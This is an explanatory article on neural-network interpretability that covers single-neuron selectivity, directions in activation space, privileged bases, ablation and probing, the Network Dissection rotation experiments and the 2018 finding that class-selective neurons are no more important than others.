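# Single-neuron selectivity, polysemantic neurons and superposition: were neural networks opaque at the level of neurons?

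## Neurons, directions and ablation

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure automatically adjusts the millions or billions of numbers that govern those steps until the outputs are right often enough. The resulting network can work very well even though the people who built it have little idea how. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out how such networks work, and mechanistic interpretability is the part of it that tries to explain their internal computation.

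Explanations of a network can start with the neuron, the smallest part that produces its own signal. Researchers found neurons that respond to curves or to dog heads, which raised the hope that a long enough catalogue of them would explain the whole network. Between 2013 and 2020, several studies cast doubt on this by finding that neurons with a clear speciality mattered no more than others and that many neurons responded to unrelated things. The theory of superposition, which holds that a layer represents more properties of the input than it has neurons, offered an explanation in 2022. From 2023 onward, researchers reported finding readable parts in the same layers using sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that re-describe a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a long list.

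Even if a person can't say what each single neuron in a layer stands for, they may still be able to read something else in the layer's activity. A layer with only two neurons can show how this happens.

### A layer as a point in space

A typical layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, then passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each result is the activation of one neuron. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses "neuron" strictly for a value that comes out of such a function, and calls any other number inside the network a "unit" or a "dimension". Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, slide the same filter across the whole picture. This produces a grid of activations called a feature map, and the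 whole map counts as one neuron.

For each input, two neurons give two numbers, which can be plotted as a point on graph paper. A layer of four thousand neurons gives a point in a space with four thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the same arithmetic applies. This is the layer's activation space, and each neuron is one of its axes.

Here is an invented layer with neurons A and B, and its activations for four photographs.

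| Photograph | A | B | B − A | 2A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark, no dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dark, dog | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| bright, no dog | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| bright, dog | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Someone who studies the neurons one at a time will conclude that both detect brightness, since both are higher for every bright photograph than for any dark one. Neither neuron alone shows whether there is a dog. B is 2 for a dark photograph with a dog and 3 for a bright one without, so no threshold on B separates the photographs with dogs from the rest, and the same is true of A. But B − A is 1 with a dog and 0 without. Similarly, 2A − B gives the brightness, whether or not there is a dog. So for dogs, the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes.

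The literature calls a combination like B − A a direction. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) defines a single direction as the activation of one neuron or of some linear combination of neurons, so a neuron is the special case in which only one neuron has a nonzero weight. The weights (−1, 1) define a line through the activation space, and B − A measures how far along that line a point lies.

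The table also follows a pattern that many researchers expect of real networks. A dog in the picture adds (1, 2) to the activations, brightness adds (3, 3), and a photograph with both gets the sum, (4, 5). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear when each feature has its own arrow in activation space and the activations are the sum of the arrows of the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A feature, roughly, is a property of the input that the network itself represents. A precise definition is hard to give, and Elhage and colleagues consider three candidates without committing to any.

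The arrow that a feature adds is generally not the set of weights that recovers the feature. Using the dog arrow as weights gives A + 2B, which is 5 for the dark dog and 9 for the bright photograph with no dog. The dog and brightness arrows point in nearly the same direction, so brightness also raises the result. With two features and two neurons, some other set of weights can always remove this effect, provided that the arrows do not lie on the same line. A third feature would remove that guarantee, and superposition describes this case, in which there are more features than neurons.

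*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compares two research traditions. One looks for single neurons that specialise, for instance in sentiment or in whether a subject and its verb agree in number. The other looks for directions, and goes back to word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. For example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Neuroscientists have argued for decades about the same two approaches to the brain.

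### Why the neuron axes are special

Any mix of neurons is a direction, so there are infinitely many directions. The few that lie along the neuron axes might be expected to mean more than the rest because of the nonlinear function. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on where the axes are. Suppose the weighted sums of two neurons are (3, −1). ReLU turns them into (3, 0). If we instead rotate the axes counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply ReLU along the new axes and rotate back, the result is (1, 1). The neuron axes are therefore unlike any others in this layer.

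Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. They contrast it with the word embedding. If all the embeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the next set of weights undoes the multiplication, the model behaves exactly as before although every coordinate has changed, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. Where the basis is privileged, training may push features towards the axes, but it need not. The invented layer above has a privileged basis if its activations come out of a ReLU, and its dog feature still lies off the axes. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether neurons are readable, but does not guarantee that they are.

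Transformers, the design behind today's language models, have layers of both kinds. Each block of a transformer contains an attention part, which moves information between words, and a small ordinary network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which has neurons in the strict sense. The residual stream connects the blocks, and an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The stream is a running total that every part reads from and adds its output to. The reading and the adding are both linear, with no ReLU in between. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one could therefore rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same behaviour. (They set aside layer normalization, a rescaling step that they expect to make little difference.) By design, then, the residual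 stream has no privileged coordinates and no neurons.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those coordinates took on extreme values. If the basis had been arbitrary, large features should have spread out over many coordinates. Yet when they rotated a version of the model with simplified normalization, its performance barely changed, so the finished model did not need its axes. They suspected that the cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately and so treats the axes as special, but they said they had not proved it. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappears in a small model trained with plain gradient descent instead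 of Adam.

De Varda and colleagues matched each residual coordinate of one language model with its most similar coordinate in another, then repeated the matching after a random rotation. Across 12 comparisons, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The gap is small, but it had the same sign in every pair, so it is real. The best rotation they could find gave a far higher correlation than the original axes. The residual axes are slightly special as a by-product of training, whereas an MLP's neuron axes are special by construction. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a theoretical treatment, similarly concludes that the MLP and attention parts have privileged axes and the residual stream has none.

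### Selective neurons and ablation

A selective neuron responds much more strongly to one kind of input than to the rest. Both neurons in the table are selective for bright photographs: A averages 3.5 on the bright ones and 0.5 on the dark ones, and B averages 4 and 1. For image classifiers, where each picture has a label such as "tabby cat", researchers use an index that compares a neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for the other classes.

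Selectivity describes what activates a neuron, which is a separate question from how much the network depends on it. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) traces both questions to neuroscience, where researchers study a cell's preferred stimulus to answer the first and silence the cell to see what goes wrong to answer the second. Silencing is easy in an artificial network. In ablation, the experimenter holds a neuron at a fixed value whatever the input, leaves the weights unchanged, and measures how much accuracy falls. A group of neurons can be ablated in the same way, and a direction can be ablated by removing each activation vector's component along it.

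The choice of fixed value can change how important a neuron appears. Suppose the next layer of the invented network answers "day" whenever 2A − B is above 1.5, and "night" otherwise. It gets all four photographs right. Holding A at zero makes two of the four answers wrong, and holding it at its average, 2, makes all four wrong. For B, zero does more damage than the average, 2.5, because zero makes one answer wrong and the average makes none wrong. In the image networks of Morcos and colleagues, the average did more damage than zero, so they used zero throughout. Either choice can be defended. Zero may be a value that the neuron rarely takes, so the later layers receive unfamiliar input, while the average keeps the typical level and removes only the variation.

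A and B are equally selective, each with a gap of 3 between bright and dark, but ablating A is much worse than ablating B. An observer could not have predicted this difference from their selectivity.

### Carrying information and using it

The day-or-night network also shows that a layer can contain information that the network never uses. B − A shows without error whether a dog is present. But a dog adds (1, 2) to the activations, which changes 2A − B by 2 − 2 = 0, so a dog never affects the answer.

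The usual tool for finding out what information a layer carries is a probe, a classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the layer's activations. A probe that does well shows that the information is there, but it may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it, and later layers may never use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this difference between what a probe can detect and what the model uses as a main limitation of the method. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

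Holding B at zero makes the network call the dark photograph with the dog a day scene, so the network depends on B. B's role in producing the answer is to cancel the dog's contribution to A, not to detect brightness or dogs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance (changing this part changes the output) from causal role (what the part does in the computation). An ablation on its own establishes only causal relevance.

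The gap between carrying information and using it also appears in networks that were not designed to show it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. A probe could estimate each position's nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a randomly chosen link. These models have two layers and one attention head each, so the result may not carry over to large ones. Further tests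 also suggested that the depth directions help to determine where the attention should go, so the removal result is safest read as showing that the network can do without them, not that it makes no use of them.

An ablation can fail to show that a model uses the information in the ablated neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the 768 coordinates of one layer's hidden state in a multilingual language model by how strongly they differed between masculine and feminine words in Spanish. They call these coordinates neurons, though they are not neurons by the strict definition. Setting the top 50 to zero led to wrong predictions in only 1% of cases. Shifting the same 50 towards the values typical of the other gender led to wrong predictions in 49% of cases, and in 37% the model produced the right word in the wrong form.

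Probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to which activations affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little of the count from the object positions, but swapping in activations from another image flipped the model's predictions. In the last layer, probes recovered the count very well from those positions, but the same swap no longer changed the answer.

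The same holds beyond single neurons. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that tells true statements from false ones inside a language model and broke it down into parts learned by a sparse autoencoder. The parts that lined up best with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's answers, and the researchers had to intervene on the parts to tell the two groups apart.

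## 2013–2017: Does a single neuron mean more than a random direction?

The argument over whether meaning is carried by single cells or by patterns across many cells is older than deep learning. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed five "dogmas" about perception. One was that to understand the nervous system, we should study the interactions between cells, since behaviour depends on the pattern of those interactions. Another was that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible, so each active neuron has to carry a good deal of meaning. Neurophysiologists have since looked for neurons, or groups of neurons, whose firing correlates with a specific percept (*The neuron doctrine of binocular rivalry*, 2013).

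Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described an alternative to giving each thing its own unit in an artificial network, which they called a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. Their example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees and gorillas each have their own unit, the new fact changes only the chimpanzee unit's connections. If the two apes have similar patterns, learning the fact also makes the network more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. When the items are unrelated, the same overlap is harmful, an effect they call interference. Patterns at right angles to one another would prevent interference, but they would also prevent the generalisation.

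Smolensky's chapter "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models" (PDP is parallel distributed processing) appeared in the same collection, the two volumes of Rumelhart and McClelland (1986). Two years later, in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky pointed out that nobody specifies what values the hidden units of a trained network should take. The network learns what they compute, which leaves open whether a person could name any of them.

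Neuroscientists also found cells that did not fit Barlow's picture well. In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues reported that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of things the animal must keep track of, such as a certain picture during a certain task. Barrett and colleagues cite this as one of several studies that found that clearly tuned neurons are fairly uncommon, and that neurons with ambiguous tuning often contain a lot of information about the task, especially when researchers analyse them as a population.

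### The random-direction experiment

To find out what a neuron in an image network responds to, computer vision researchers ran many images through the network, picked the few that activated the neuron most strongly, and looked for what those images had in common. If they all showed dogs, the researchers concluded that the neuron detected dogs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) applied the same procedure to random directions in activation space.

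Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations for an image x. The top images for neuron i are those that maximise φ(x) · eᵢ, where eᵢ is a list with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and looked for the images that maximise φ(x) · v. For the invented layer with neurons A and B, v might be (0.6, −0.8), which would rank the photographs by 0.6A − 0.8B. They used images outside the training set, first with a network that reads handwritten digits and then with AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers and 60 million parameters.

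The top images for a random direction resembled one another about as much as the top images for a neuron did. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that most of the semantic information seems to lie in "the entire space of activations, rather than the individual units". They also questioned the conjecture that networks sort the sources of variation in their input into separate coordinates, citing the meaningful directions that researchers had found in word embeddings. In 2021 other researchers reproduced the random-direction finding in BERT, a language model.

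In this experiment, the top images for individual neurons shared something recognisable, but so did the top images for random directions. The result shows that neurons were no more special than random directions by this test, but it does not show that they were unreadable.

The test was also easy to pass. Szegedy and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, and only among the handful of images with the highest activations. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that visual inspection can act as a Rorschach test for the researcher, and that people too readily assume a visualisation is representative of a neuron's behaviour. In an example they take from Huszár, a neuron responds to images of random noise. A method that computes the "optimal" image for that neuron may produce a plain gray square, which looks nothing like the noise the neuron responds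 to.

### Matching neurons to concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score. They assembled images with labels marking, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears. The concepts range from colours and textures to objects, parts of objects and whole scenes.

They studied convolutional layers, where each neuron is a whole feature map. For each neuron, they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, across all positions in all images. They enlarged the feature map to the size of the picture and marked the area above the threshold. For each concept, they then computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the marked area and the concept's area divided by the total area that either one covers, with both summed over the whole collection. They counted a neuron as a detector for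 a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. If several concepts passed, they kept only the one with the highest IoU.

A threshold of 0.04 is low. If the neuron marks 100 pixels and lamps also cover 100 pixels, 8 pixels of overlap are enough, since 8 divided by 192 is about 0.042. But chance would give far less. A random 0.5% of the image area, compared with a concept that covers 1% of it, scores about 0.003. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer journal version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found detectors for buses and airplanes with scores above 0.25, far higher than the minimum.

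The researchers also checked the labels against human opinion. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at 15 images with the strongly activating patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 neurons, about three quarters. For those 194, a second round of raters accepted the human description in 91% of cases and the automatic label in 71%. In the first layer, only 57 of 96 neurons had an accepted description, and the second-round figures were 82% for human descriptions and 37% for automatic labels.

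Keeping only one label per neuron hides part of what some neurons do. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, Zhou and colleagues show one neuron that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. Other studies from these years, one by members of the same team, reported equally striking specialized neurons. These included a detector for table lamps in a scene classifier, a detector for bicycle wheels in an object classifier, and the "sentiment neuron" of Radford and colleagues (2017), which tracked whether a product review was positive or negative.

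### Rotating the axes

A readable neuron could be nothing special if most directions in its layer are readable. Bau and colleagues treated this as the default hypothesis because of the 2013 result. Their alternative was that readable directions are rare and that training aligns them with the neurons. Under the default hypothesis, randomly rotating the axes should change which concepts have detectors but not how many detectors there are, whereas under the alternative the number should fall.

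Bau and colleagues used the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene. The layer has 256 neurons, so its activations at each position in an image form a point in a 256-dimensional space. They rotated this space at random and computed the activations along the rotated axes. Each rotated axis is a mixture of all 256 neurons, with a typical weight of about 1/16 on each, so no single neuron dominates it. They then ran the matching procedure on the rotated axes, treating each one as a neuron.

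The full rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation 10 times with AlexNets trained on a larger set of scene categories and on objects. The count dropped in both, and it dropped further in the scene network, which started with more detectors.

The rotation loses no information. If f is the part of the network up to this layer, g is the rest, and Q is the rotation, then a network that receives Qf(x) and first applies the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, gives the same answers as the original, since g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)). Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations without a built-in reverse rotation. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier with 50.3% accuracy and retrained its last three layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the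 original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

Accuracy therefore doesn't require readable neurons, and the number a network has depends on its design and training. Batch normalization, a rescaling step that speeds up training, considerably reduced the number of concept detectors while accuracy stayed about the same (50.5% against 50.0%). Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes easily during training, which would have much the same effect as their deliberate rotation. When they tripled the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 neurons, accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point, but detectors appeared for many more concepts. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons did not add significantly more.

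Szegedy and colleagues and Bau and colleagues thus gave opposite answers to nearly the same question, partly because they measured different things. Zhou and colleagues found rotated axes whose top images looked as consistent as a neuron's. One seemed to detect heads well, but over the whole collection it matched heads less well than the best single neuron did. The top images alone don't show this difference, which may be why the random directions of 2013 looked so meaningful.

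The two studies also examined different layers. Szegedy and colleagues wrote about the last feature layer, which in AlexNet is fully connected, so each neuron takes input from all the neurons in the layer below and there are no feature maps. Neurons in such layers may be harder to interpret. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that they tend to respond to a variety of concepts, and that the image that most activates one of them is a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Each result could be right for its own kind of layer. The rotation test is better evidence on whether neurons are more interpretable than random directions, because it scores every image in the collection and has an explicit control.

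The experiment gives a poor score to any direction that matches a concept missing from the 1,197, however readable that direction is. It also compared neurons with random directions, not with the best directions a search might find, so neurons could beat random directions even in a layer with many readable directions that don't line up with single neurons. Random rotation has nevertheless remained a standard control, and De Varda and colleagues used it on the residual stream in 2026.

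### Three claims of opacity

To say that a network is opaque can mean at least three things:

- (a) Opacity of neurons: a person cannot read single neurons.
- (b) Opacity of features: the activations have no readable parts under any description, whether in terms of neurons, directions or anything else.
- (c) Opacity of computation: a person cannot follow the computation from part to part, from the input to the answer.

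A network can have interpretable features even when its individual neurons are hard to interpret. The axes of the rotated AlexNet match 80% fewer concepts than the original neurons did, and an observer who didn't know about the rotation and tried to interpret them one at a time might well give up. Yet undoing the rotation would recover every detector. Interpretable features are also not enough to explain the computation, because a list of what 256 neurons detect does not show how the next layer combines them.

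*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gave the field its usual vocabulary for transparency by distinguishing three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part ("each input, parameter, and calculation") has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will reach a unique solution.

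A neuron's activation is the result of a calculation, so a network whose neurons nobody can explain is not decomposable in this sense. But Lipton doesn't say that deep networks fail this test. He questions the common view that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, and he sees deep networks as having an advantage on decomposability because they usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which mean something to a person. A linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to perform as well. He does say that deep learning lacks algorithmic transparency, but that claim is about training, and it could be true even if people could read the neurons and features and follow the computation.

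Later definitions of decomposability name different parts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) keeps Lipton's inputs, parameters and calculations. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) lists components "such as neurons, layers, blocks", and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) lists input features, weights and shape functions (curves that show how a prediction varies with one input). The choice matters because the rotated AlexNet does badly if the parts are its axes and much better if they are the original neurons' directions.

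Szegedy and colleagues claimed only that neurons are no more readable than random directions, not that they are unreadable. Their result counts against opaque features, since almost any direction they tried seemed to mean something. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* comes closer to claiming that neurons are opaque, but it only admits ignorance about certain layers ("how little we know") and calls for more research. Bau and colleagues argued that a good share of neurons are interpretable, though they expected networks to spread some concepts over several units. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), from the same line of work, states more confidently that many interpretable units appear in state-of-the-art models, and that observing and manipulating them makes it possible to understand the structure of what a network has learned.

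Hinton and colleagues come nearest to the claim about computation. They write that if a network's computation depends on the whole distributed pattern of influences among its units, the feeling of understanding it "can often be illusory", even for someone who set all the connections by hand. They are warning against overconfidence, and they do not conclude that nobody could follow such a network. Nor do they think its activity is unreadable, since they describe an active unit as a "microfeature" of an item and suggest that one group of units could hold a pattern common to all apes while another group distinguishes one ape from the next.

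Researchers who gave up on single neurons mostly turned to other units of analysis. Barrett and colleagues recommend methods that look for simple structure in whole populations of neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives neurons that respond to unrelated things as a main reason to prefer directions, and notes that researchers can often find directions that encode single features. It also points out that in a nonlinear network, scaling up a layer's activations can switch neurons in later layers on or off, so a direction's effect may depend on how strongly it is active, even when its meaning is agreed.

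Following the computation also requires knowing which parts the network depends on, and the rotation test can't show that. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) repeats the finding that neurons match concepts better than random directions do, then examines what a single neuron contributes to classification. Morcos and colleagues had ablated selective neurons earlier that year to study a similar question.

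## 2018: Selective neurons prove no more important than others

Ari Morcos, David Barrett, Neil Rabinowitz and Matthew Botvinick, of the AI company DeepMind, found that neurons preferring one class of image were no more important to the network than neurons with no clear preference. They presented the study at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations.

Most of the study by Morcos and colleagues is about what distinguishes a network that has memorised its training examples from one that generalises, meaning that it does well on inputs it never saw in training. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017 that a network can memorise a large training set even when its labels are random. Morcos and colleagues turned to selectivity only in their last experiments, but the earlier ones had given them reason to doubt that selective neurons were needed.

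### Three networks and how the researchers damaged them

The first network was a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The third was ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. All three used ReLU. The perceptron in the selectivity experiments had 128 neurons in each hidden layer, while the CIFAR-10 network had 2,816 feature maps in total.

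The researchers ablated neurons both one at a time and cumulatively. In cumulative ablation, they held more and more neurons at zero, in a random order, and measured accuracy as they went. The resulting curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance, when all the neurons are at zero. They repeated this with ten random orders because the damage depends on which neurons go first.

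The area under the curve measures how well a network withstands ablation. Take two invented networks that start with perfect accuracy on a task with ten classes. With a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its neurons ablated, the first has accuracies of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the second has 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The areas are about 0.74 and 0.39. The researchers would say the second network relies more on single directions, because its accuracy falls more when a few neurons are ablated.

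They set ablated neurons to zero rather than to their mean activation because using the mean had done more damage in cumulative ablations of their CIFAR-10 networks. They did not establish why, but zero is usually a very common value for a ReLU neuron. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes an AlexNet neuron whose activation was exactly zero for about 597,000 of some 720,000 photographs.

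Setting a component to zero can do more damage than setting it to its mean. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of ablation. It deletes information that later layers would have used, and it can also "spoof" those layers by giving them a value that signals a different input or conflicts with everything else they receive. To get closer to the first effect alone, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model, with sentences that it has to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean. Their components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are much larger than neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, still set parts of language models to zero, but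 they repeated the experiments with the mean and reached the same conclusions.

### Networks that memorise are easier to break

To force a network to memorise, the researchers shuffled some of the training labels. Each label stayed as common as before, but the shuffled ones were unrelated to their pictures, so the network could get those pictures right only by remembering them. The researchers measured accuracy on the training set because testing such a network on new pictures would be pointless. They ablated neurons in every layer of the perceptron, but only feature maps in the last three layers of the other two networks.

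In all three cases, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly faster than those trained on true labels, though more shuffling did not always mean a faster loss. The researchers' explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a pattern, so a memorising network uses more of its directions, and damaging any one of them is more likely to affect something it needs.

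Ablating neurons disturbs only directions along the neuron axes. To disturb other directions too, the researchers added random noise to all the neurons at once, scaled to how much each one normally varies. Among the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they tested this way, those that had memorised were again more fragile.

Shuffled labels are an extreme case, and the difference might have disappeared with ordinary data. So the researchers trained 200 networks of the same design on unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the pictures and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five networks that generalised best withstood cumulative ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, robustness to ablation, measured by the area under the curve, seemed to jump between regimes instead of changing smoothly with generalisation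 error. The researchers thought this jump might come from the particular solutions that training found. Within clusters of networks, those that generalised better were still more robust.

If fragile networks generalise badly, ablation might identify a poor network without test data. The researchers trained 192 more CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings, and compared the area under each ablation curve with test accuracy. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order), was 0.914. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. It had the highest test accuracy of the 48 in only 13% of draws, but was among the top five in 83%. They regarded this as a proof of principle on simple data.

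Dropout switches off a random fraction of the neurons at each training step, which might teach a network not to depend on any one of them. The MNIST perceptrons trained with dropout lost very little accuracy until the share of ablated neurons reached the fraction used in training. Beyond that point, those trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true ones. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can protect itself against dropout by copying the information in one direction to a few others, with no more copies than it needs. If so, a neuron with a copy elsewhere could be ablated on its own with no visible damage, whatever it responds to.

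Batch normalization worked better. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust to ablation than networks trained without it. It also made the feature maps much less selective. Without it, a large fraction of them strongly preferred one class. Bau and colleagues had similarly found that batch normalization reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet. Batch normalization also helps networks to generalise, so selective neurons might not be very important, and the researchers then tested this.

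### The class selectivity index

They borrowed their measure from neuroscience. For each neuron, take its average activation for each class over the test set (in a convolutional network, first average over the whole feature map). Call the highest of these class averages *m*, and the average for all the other classes *r*. The class selectivity index is

(*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

It is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class, and 1 if it responds to one class only.

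Suppose there are ten classes, as in CIFAR-10. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for each of the other nine classes scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Another neuron averages 0.9 for cats, 0.9 for trucks and 0 for the other eight classes. Its highest average is also 0.9, and its mean over the other nine classes is 0.9 / 9 = 0.1, so it also scores 0.8. The index therefore does not distinguish a neuron that could reasonably be called a cat neuron from one that responds to two unrelated things.

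This gets worse with more classes. A neuron that responds equally to *k* of *C* classes and not at all to the rest has an index of (*C* − *k*) / (*C* + *k* − 2). In ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a neuron that responds equally to ten unrelated classes and no others scores 0.98.

Gale and colleagues applied the index to AlexNet. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons they examined scored above 0.9. One neuron from the layer before, the one that is usually zero, scored 0.92, and 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. But 72 of the 1,241 butterfly photographs did not activate it. At the activation threshold that best separates butterflies from everything else, more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold showed something else, because butterflies are so rare in the collection that a small share of the other photographs outnumbers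 them. They concluded that the index gives misleadingly high estimates of selectivity and that this neuron should not be called a butterfly detector.

A neuron can score a perfect 1 on the selectivity index and still be almost useless. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that responds to ten pictures of cats and to nothing else. The paper compares the index with precision, the share of a neuron's most activating pictures that belong to the most common class among them. Over the top 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, this neuron's precision is only 0.11, because the 990 pictures after the ten cats are tied at zero activation, and about a tenth of those are cats by chance.

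The index can also understate how much information a neuron carries. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a perfect measure of information, because a neuron that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. If a neuron's average activations for the ten classes are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.0, every class has a different average, but the index is only 0.33.

### Selectivity against damage

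The researchers then ablated neurons one at a time in networks trained on true labels. They compared each neuron's selectivity with the resulting increase in test loss, which measures how far the network's answers on new pictures are from the right ones.

In the MNIST perceptron, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095, so selectivity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in damage rank. Many highly selective neurons could be removed with almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, which means that removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In ResNet-50, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

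Depth explains part of the negative correlation between selectivity and importance. Selectivity rose from the early layers to the late ones in both convolutional networks, and ablation did more damage in early layers than in late ones in all three networks. Pooling neurons from every layer therefore combines many early neurons that are unselective and important with many late ones that are selective and dispensable. This would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When the researchers looked at each layer separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

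Barrett and colleagues note in their review that early neurons respond mainly to features like edges, and an edge is a poor clue to any one class. The neurons that look like object detectors are in the later layers, and for those the study found that selectivity doesn't predict importance in either direction. This is a weaker result than a reader might infer from the −0.428.

The researchers repeated the tests with mutual information, which measures how much the neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. It gives credit to a neuron for information about several classes, as the index does not. The difference is easy to see in neurons that are simply on for every picture in some classes and off for all others, with ten equally common classes:

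| Neuron is on for | Selectivity index | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| one class | 1.00 | 0.47 bits |
| two classes | 0.80 | 0.72 bits |
| five classes | 0.38 | 1.00 bit |

The two measures rank these neurons in opposite orders. In the real networks, batch normalization lowered selectivity but raised mutual information, so it seems to spread information about several classes into each feature map. Mutual information was also a poor predictor of damage, although there seemed to be some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. This makes the main result more convincing, since it does not depend on one index. But mutual information does not measure readability either, since the neuron that is on for five unrelated classes has the highest score in the table and would be the hardest of the three to name.

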